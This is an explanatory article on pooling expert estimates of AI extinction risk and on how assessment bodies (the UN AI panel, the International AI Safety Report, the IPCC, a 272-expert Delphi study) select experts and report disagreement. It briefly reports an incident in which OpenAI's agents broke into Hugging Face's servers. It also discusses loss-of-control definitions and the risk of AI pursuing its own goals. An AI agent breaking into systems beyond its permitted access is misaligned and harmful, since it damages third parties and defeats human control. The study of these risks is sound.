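Multilevel models deal with this by moving the average of a small group towards the average of the whole sample:

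**adjusted group average = λ × group average + (1 − λ) × overall average**

**λ = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²/n)**

Here σ is the standard deviation of answers within groups, τ is the standard deviation of the groups' true averages, and *n* is the size of the group. Suppose σ is 23 percentage points, as on ESPAI's extinction question, and τ is 3. A group of 500 keeps about 89% of its difference from the overall average, a group of 17 keeps 22%, and a group of two keeps 3%. Analysts can then weight the adjusted averages by population share. However, the adjustment makes a small group with genuinely unusual views look closer to average than it is.

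Both methods help show what AI researchers believe. They are much less useful for estimating the chance of extinction, because a region's share of researchers doesn't determine how good its evidence is. If Western universities doubled their enrolment and taught the new students the same arguments, a representative survey should give Western-educated researchers more weight, but their pooled opinion would be hardly any better evidence about AI.

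The value of adding people depends on how far their errors are related. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two members of a group, then

**effective number of forecasters = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)**

If ρ is 0.25 in both regions, the 80 Western-educated members provide as much information as 3.9 independent forecasters, and the 20 Asian-educated members as much as 3.5. Weighting by these numbers gives about 7.4%, compared with 7.5% from counting the regions equally. An organiser who cares only about accuracy could therefore have good reason to give a smaller region nearly as much weight as a larger one. This argument requires forecasters in each region to share errors that those in the other region don't. If errors are unrelated to location, weighting by headcount is better.

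### Why the cause of a gap matters

Two forecasts can reasonably be combined into very different pooled estimates, depending on why they differ. Throughout the table, the panel's members answer 5% and 10%, but the assumed reason for the gap changes.

| Assumed reason for the gap | Remedy | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Both regions started at 2% and saw separate evidence | Share the evidence | 22% |
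| Western-educated members really believe 10% but fear their employers | Collect anonymous answers | 10% |
| Asian-educated members answered a version of the question that doubles the odds | Ask everyone the same question | 5% |
| Worried researchers in Asia replied more often, and the true average there is 6% | Follow up or model non-response | 5.2% |
| The regions have different priors | None | 5% and 10%, shown separately |

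The first estimate is higher than either region's because each region's evidence points towards more risk. Starting from odds of 1 to 49, one region's evidence multiplies the odds by 2.6 and the other's by 5.4, which gives a probability of 22%, so a plain average of the two regions' estimates would be much too low.

Sharing evidence may not resolve the disagreement. The discussions that Karger and colleagues organised did not close the XPT gap, and if the remaining gap comes from different priors, no pooling rule can show whose prior is right.

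When groups have opposing interests, such as company staff and safety campaigners, averaging their estimates cancels the resulting biases only if the biases are about equally large. It is safer to measure the bias, for example by comparing signed and anonymous answers, and correct for it before pooling.

Wording effects are easier to correct if the organisers assigned the question versions at random. When two surveys used different questions, analysts have to guess the adjustment. The public's estimate was 2% on one question and roughly one in tens of millions in the "1 in X" format. Averaging the two would give about 1%, which doesn't describe the answer to either question.

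Correcting for non-response requires knowing who didn't reply. In the earlier example, where 30% of worried people and 10% of the others responded, counting each response from the others three times recovers the true mean of 7.4%. Organisers of real surveys don't know response rates by level of worry, but they can report how much the result changes under several plausible assumptions about those rates.

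### The rules applied to regions and to the XPT

Regional weights can change the combined estimate. In the stylised panel, the arithmetic mean is 6% if people count equally and 7.5% if regions do. The table also pools the final XPT medians for AI extinction by 2100, which were 3% for 29 AI experts and 0.38% for 88 superforecasters. This calculation treats everyone as if they gave their group's median.

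| Rule | Panel, people equal | Panel, regions equal | XPT, people equal | XPT, groups equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 6.0% | 7.5% | 1.03% | 1.69% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.8% | 7.1% | 0.64% | 1.07% |
| Median | 5.0% | 7.5% | 0.38% | 1.69% |
| Trimmed mean, 10% from each end | 5.6% | 7.5% | 0.86% | 1.69% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized (*a* = 1.5) | 1.5% | 2.1% | 0.05% | 0.11% |

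When the two groups count equally, any number between their estimates is a median, and the table uses the midpoint.

Trimming can remove all of a minority's answers. If the organisers dropped 20% of the panel's answers from each end instead of 10%, they would lose every Asian-educated member's answer and get exactly 5%. Extremizing away from 50% gives results below every individual estimate in the example. That would make sense only if the members had started near 50% and had separate reasons to become less worried.

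The next table compares the effects of three choices. The weights row uses the arithmetic mean, and the rule row counts people equally.

| Choice | Panel: change in points | Panel: ratio of odds | XPT: change in points | XPT: ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which group to believe | 5.0 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 8.1 |
| Count groups equally instead of people | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Arithmetic mean instead of geometric mean of odds | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

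Choosing between experts and superforecasters affects the combined estimate far more than reweighting regions does. The panel's regional estimates range from 5% to 10%, so their arithmetic mean stays within that range whatever weights the regions get. The choice of averaging rule also has little effect on the panel's result, because 5% and 10% are fairly close together.

These calculations understate how much the pooling rule matters because they ignore disagreement within each group. With the XPT's individual forecasts, the choice of rule changed the estimated annual risk by a factor of about 22, while the two groups' medians differed by a factor of eight. An organisation that carefully balances its panel by region but doesn't explain its choice of pooling rule has not examined the more important decision.

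### Whether to publish a single number

A pooled estimate can hide the most useful information in a survey, such as a split between two camps of forecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project on disagreement about AI risk, the concerned group's final median was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The arithmetic mean of the two is 10%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%. Neither is close to either group's median.

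Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts of advanced AI to structure scenarios rather than treating them as point estimates. They note that defence planners prepare for plausible and serious crises without first agreeing on a probability. They also argue that a 20% forecast gives officials little information about whether a particular policy would reduce the risk. Officials also need to know whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values, they argue, and a single number doesn't show this.

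It is also unclear whether anyone can produce a reliable estimate. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes ordinary forecasting tournaments as poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good short-run proxies are hard to find. In the post *Is it so much to ask*, the author reports usually believing the combined forecasts on sites like Metaculus, but finding none of those for existential risk reliable.

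The main reply is that people use estimates even when none are published. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger argued that decision-makers already rely on implicit forecasts, their own and other people's, when they think about complex problems. A government that spends nothing on a risk is acting as if the risk were too small to justify the cost. Publishing an estimate at least lets others see and criticise the assumption.

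Whether a decision needs a pooled number depends on where the groups' estimates fall relative to the point at which the decision changes. If a safety measure would remove a fraction *r* of a risk, and the harm would cost *L*, the measure is worth its cost *c* when

**probability of harm > c ÷ (r × L)**

Suppose a measure costs $100 billion, would remove a tenth of the risk, and addresses a harm valued at $100 trillion. It is worth its cost if the risk is above 1%. The XPT's AI experts, who put the risk at 3%, would support the measure, and its superforecasters, who put it at 0.38%, would oppose it. If every forecaster counts equally, the arithmetic mean (1.03%) is just above the threshold and the geometric mean of odds (0.64%) is below it. A decision-maker who thinks each group is equally likely to be right should give the two groups equal weight, use their arithmetic mean of 1.69%, and go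 ahead.

If the measure cost $10 billion, the threshold would be 0.1% and both groups would support it. At $500 billion, the threshold would be 5% and both would oppose it. Nobody would need to pool the estimates in either case. Survey organisers rarely know which decisions their readers face, so a pooled figure is most useful alongside each group's estimates and the rule used to combine them. Readers can then apply their own thresholds and see whether the disagreement affects their decision.

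## How assessment bodies choose experts and report disagreement

The two main international assessments of AI describe the danger of catastrophe in words and don't combine their experts' estimates into a probability. They try to balance regions and institutions mainly through their choice of writers and reviewers. Climate science has a longer record of reporting uncertainty to governments. The 2025 Delphi study of 272 experts is an example of a panel that did give numbers.

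### Who writes and who reviews

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a 2023 summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park in Britain. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it and has final responsibility for the text. A team of more than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel. The panel commented on a draft, as did senior researchers, 18 companies and many civil society groups. The writers had full discretion over the content, so they could keep a sentence even if a government or company objected to it.

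Bengio and colleagues name 29 countries that nominated advisers. The list includes China, India, Kenya and Nigeria, but not the United States. However, many of the writers work at American universities and research groups, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the draft. No Chinese AI developer is listed as a reviewer.

The writers are much less regionally balanced than the advisory panel. Nearly all work in Europe or North America, and the clearest exception is Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing. No writer lists a frontier AI company as an employer. The writers' backgrounds matter because they decide which evidence goes into a draft, and reviewers mostly react to what is already there.

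The senior advisers' opinions about risk vary widely. One, Geoffrey Hinton, has a p(doom) of 10% to 20%, while another, Thomas Dietterich, declined to take the ESPAI survey because of its focus on existential risk. The text reports such differences by describing the competing views. On jobs, for example, some economists expect new work to offset the losses, while others expect large falls in employment and wages. The text treats a plateau, steady improvement and dramatic acceleration in AI progress to 2030 as all plausible, and illustrates the range with four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

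With this approach, readers learn what the disagreement is about, but not how many experts are on each side. "Some economists" could mean a tenth of the profession or half of it. The writers do give numbers in places, sometimes separately for different groups, as with the forecasts of a sharp acceleration from AI forecasting experts and superforecasters.

### The UN panel's quotas

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has much stricter rules on region, set by the General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation, and none can work for the UN. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

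More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel, according to its FAQ. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, 19 women and 21 men, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. They elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The United States complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN chose the panel, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. The UN replied that three of its bodies had reviewed the candidates independently. Its published criteria list expertise, region and gender, but not how the reviewers weighed them against one another.

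The cap on nationality gives the countries that build AI a small share of the seats. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Each has two seats, the same as Germany, while African countries have eight between them. The panel has to be credible to every UN member, so its membership is probably very different from that of a panel chosen only for technical expertise. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, describes this as a balance between independence, expertise and political legitimacy.

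Nationality is also an imperfect guide to where someone's views were formed. Aleksandra Korolova sits on the UN's panel as a Latvian but works at Princeton University. If the UN counted members by workplace, more of them would count as American.

Members of the UN Scientific Panel on AI must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when nominated and throughout their term, and they promise not to take instructions from any government. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that outsiders cannot read these disclosures. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund), but not the amounts they gave or the conditions attached. Tucker and colleagues say this isn't evidence of improper influence. They want the declarations published and a standing committee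 that can exclude members from topics where they have a conflict of interest. They also ask whether governments can filter the panel's conclusions. According to the FAQ, the UN does not review or approve them.

The panel wrote its preliminary report in three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Its mandate includes documenting scientific disagreement, but the report presents a "broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. Readers can't tell which members rejected which points, if any did. Tucker and colleagues call this a smoothed consensus, which is only partly fair, because the report lists several questions that the evidence can't yet settle. These include whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies, but not loss of control. The report explains that productivity forecasts differ because forecasters make different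 assumptions about adoption and new kinds of work.

The panel has since published two briefs. The September brief examined the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. According to the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (UN Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), the brief doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it doesn't treat that uncertainty as a sign of safety either. The November brief covered how countries can build AI capacity (the UN Innovation Network's library lists it as UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*). The panel announced in July that its first comprehensive report will follow in 2027 (UN Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

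Bengio leads both bodies, yet they define loss of control differently. For the UN panel, it means that people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The *International AI Safety Report* also requires no clear path to regaining control. An incident that people eventually stopped could therefore count only under the UN panel's definition, and probabilities based on the two definitions would not be comparable.

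### What climate assessments do with uncertainty

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the usual model for bodies like these. Governments and observer organisations nominate its authors. An elected bureau, whose seats are divided among six world regions, then selects them, considering region, gender and range of views. For its sixth assessment, the IPCC chose 721 experts from 90 countries, and 44% of the experts came from developing countries or economies in transition. Authors disclose their interests confidentially to a committee. But governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which Tucker and colleagues consider the IPCC's most serious independence problem.

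IPCC authors report uncertainty in two ways. They assign a level of confidence, from very low to very high, based on how much evidence there is and how well experts agree about it. When they can estimate a probability, they use fixed terms, such as "likely" for at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. Tucker and colleagues recommend similar language for the UN panel. The table applies the IPCC's main scale to some estimates of extinction or disempowerment from earlier sections.

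| Group | Median estimate | IPCC term |
|---|---|---|
| Safety leaders | 25% | Unlikely (0–33%) |
| AI researchers educated in Asia | 10% | Very unlikely (0–10%) |
| AI researchers educated in Europe or North America | 5% | Very unlikely (0–10%) |
| XPT AI experts | 3% | Very unlikely (0–10%) |
| XPT superforecasters | 0.38% | Exceptionally unlikely (0–1%) |

This wording hides the regional gap, and a minister who reads that extinction is "very unlikely" may not realise that this could mean a one in ten chance. The same terms also mislead readers about ordinary climate risks. In a 2014 study covering 24 countries and 17 languages, David Budescu and colleagues found that people took the IPCC's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range next to each term helped, and the pattern was similar in every language.

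Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2007 that the search for consensus obscures extreme outcomes, using sea level as an example. That year's IPCC assessment projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets because scientists didn't understand them well enough to estimate their effect. The IPCC mentioned this omission in the text, but the range was easier to quote than the explanation of what it excluded.

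Asking experts for probabilities brought extreme outcomes back into assessments of sea-level rise. In 2019 Jonathan Bamber and colleagues questioned ice-sheet specialists and weighted their answers with Cooke's method. The combined estimate gave about a one in twenty chance that sea level would rise more than two metres by 2100 in a world five degrees warmer. The IPCC's 2021 assessment then stated that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out under very high emissions. AI risk is similar because many experts consider extinction, the outcome that matters most, improbable, and a report that needs everyone's agreement may contain little about it.

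### The Delphi study of 272 experts

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues is the largest attempt to get such numbers from AI risk specialists. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. The organisers invited 826 people directly or through other participants, and 163 of them completed the survey. The remaining participants came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks, which made it easy for people already worried about AI risk to join.

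The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts finished all of them. The list of 24 risks ranged from discrimination to AI systems pursuing their own goals, and experts rated only those they said they knew about. For each risk they rated, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years.

The top level, catastrophe, covered ten kinds of harm, with thresholds such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average probability of at least 10% if companies and governments add no new safeguards. With pragmatic, cost-effective efforts, five risks stay above 10% and all 24 stay above 5%.

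| Risk by 2030 | Catastrophe, no new safeguards | Catastrophe, pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports the researchers' warning that the categories overlap and that these figures shouldn't be combined into one number. The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how much the risks overlap. It would be 85% if the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, but it could be as low as 21.5%, the highest single figure, if the same few disasters accounted for all of them.

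The estimates are also panel means, and Saeri and colleagues report that the panel disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. They print the average distribution for each risk instead of declaring a consensus, so readers can still see the extreme outcomes.

Six of the *International AI Safety Report*'s writers also co-authored the Delphi study, and many of the study's authors served on its panel. Agreement between the two documents would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups of people.

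### What groups of 17, nine and two can show

The often-quoted figure that 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America is based on only the 211 members with a recorded region. The other 61 have no recorded region, so the true share could be from 61% to 84%. The table compares the 211 members with a recorded region to the UN panel. It counts Russia as European and Turkey as Asian, and leaves out one Delphi member listed as "other".

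| Region | UN panel, by nationality | Delphi panel, where recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Europe and North America | 15 (38%) | 167 (79%) |
| Asia, including the Middle East | 12 (30%) | 23 (11%) |
| Africa | 8 (20%) | 2 (1%) |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 (10%) | 3 (1%) |
| Oceania | 1 (3%) | 15 (7%) |

Employers are just as uneven. Of the 227 members with a recorded employer, 102 worked at universities and nine at frontier AI companies.

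The groups are even smaller for any single risk. For example, only 120 of the 272 experts claimed knowledge of dangerous capabilities. If that share held in every group, seven or eight of the 17 members from Asia (excluding the Middle East) rated that risk, along with four frontier company employees and perhaps one African. The study's published margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, so the margin on the difference between the Asian members and those from Europe and North America would be about 20 points. The whole panel averaged 21.5%, so chance could plausibly explain the difference unless the Asian average was close to zero or above 40%. The margin for frontier companies is at least 26 points.

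The panel could be used to compare North America with Europe, where the margin of error is about 12 points, or universities with other employers, where it is about 10. All members were also asked to name their three greatest concerns among the 24 risks. That question is better for comparing regions, but even there, a difference between Asian and Western members would have to exceed about 22 points to fall outside the margin of error.

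Saeri and colleagues have put their data online, but they report results only for the panel as a whole. MIT Sloan's announcement doesn't mention a comparison by region or employer either. The team plans to study next what companies say about AI risk in public documents. If the public files include each person's region and employer, an analyst could compare large groups in a day or two.

Even one expert who knows how AI fails in a particular country can describe a risk that nobody else on the panel has considered, and the others can take it into account in the next round. Two African members can't represent a continent, but they are much better than none for identifying such risks.

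### What better practice would cost

Organisers could make some improvements using answers they already have, and the easiest is to publish results by group. The main danger is false discoveries. The Delphi study has six types of employer, so comparing every pair on 24 risks would take 360 comparisons. About 18 would look statistically significant by chance alone, so analysts should choose a few comparisons in advance. Publishing results for very small groups also threatens anonymity. The study lists many panel members' names and employers, so an average for two African members would nearly reveal each person's answers. A minimum group size would prevent this, but it would also hide results for the regions that are underrepresented on the panel.

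Asking experts to record their reasons takes more time for both the experts and their readers, but it can reveal a flawed question. Saeri and colleagues asked about the welfare of AI systems, and the comments showed that some experts were thinking of harm to AI and others of harm to people. The researchers left that risk out of their main charts. Reasons can also show what experts disagree about. On AI pursuing its own goals, some argued that today's systems have no goals of their own, while others expected that by 2030 systems could sustain attacks on critical infrastructure. The organisers used a language model to summarise the comments, which may have distorted some of them. Experts may also move towards the majority view because it is the majority view. Publishing the first-round answers along with the final ones would show how much the panel's answers changed.

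To compare regions, organisers need to ask the same question in every language, with the same event, deadline and answer format. That requires human translators and a test in each country, because translation software still makes serious errors in some languages. The UN panel's preliminary report cites a machine translation into Tigrinya, spoken in Eritrea and Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". If organisers later find a flaw in the question, they must either keep the flawed wording or lose the comparison with earlier years.

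Using quotas to measure regional differences is expensive. With answers as varied as those to ESPAI's extinction question, a survey needs about 330 people per region to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap between means. Four regions would need about 1,330 people. That means some 6,600 invitations at the Delphi study's 20% completion rate, and about $66,000 in payments at ESPAI's rate of $50 per respondent. Some regions may not have 330 people who meet the study's definition of an expert. If organisers relax the definition there, they will be comparing levels of expertise as well as regions. Weighting costs almost nothing, but it can only give more influence to the few answers collected. The UN panel uses quotas for a different purpose, to make sure people from every region take part in the writing.

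A panel can keep its members' answers anonymous and still report how they vary with declared interests if a trusted office keeps a file linking names to answers. The office could publish, for example, the median estimate of members who own shares in AI companies. The Delphi study kept answers anonymous, but says only that some panel members may have commercial or policy interests. A confidential file like this could leak, however, and employees of frontier companies might refuse to take part.

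The UN panel could ask its 40 members to estimate anonymously the probability of one carefully defined catastrophe. The answers would show whether its broad consensus includes both people who say 1% and people who say 40%. This would cost almost nothing, but the highest and lowest numbers would probably get more news coverage than everything else the panel wrote.

The most expensive rule is to question the same people repeatedly and score their short-run forecasts. LEAP pays each expert up to $2,000 a year, which could total $678,000 a year for its 339 experts. Members also drop out, as a fifth of the Delphi panel did in about two months. Scoring would show which regions and employers have the experts who best forecast AI progress over a few years. The XPT's results suggest that it would show much less about whose estimates of extinction risk to trust.
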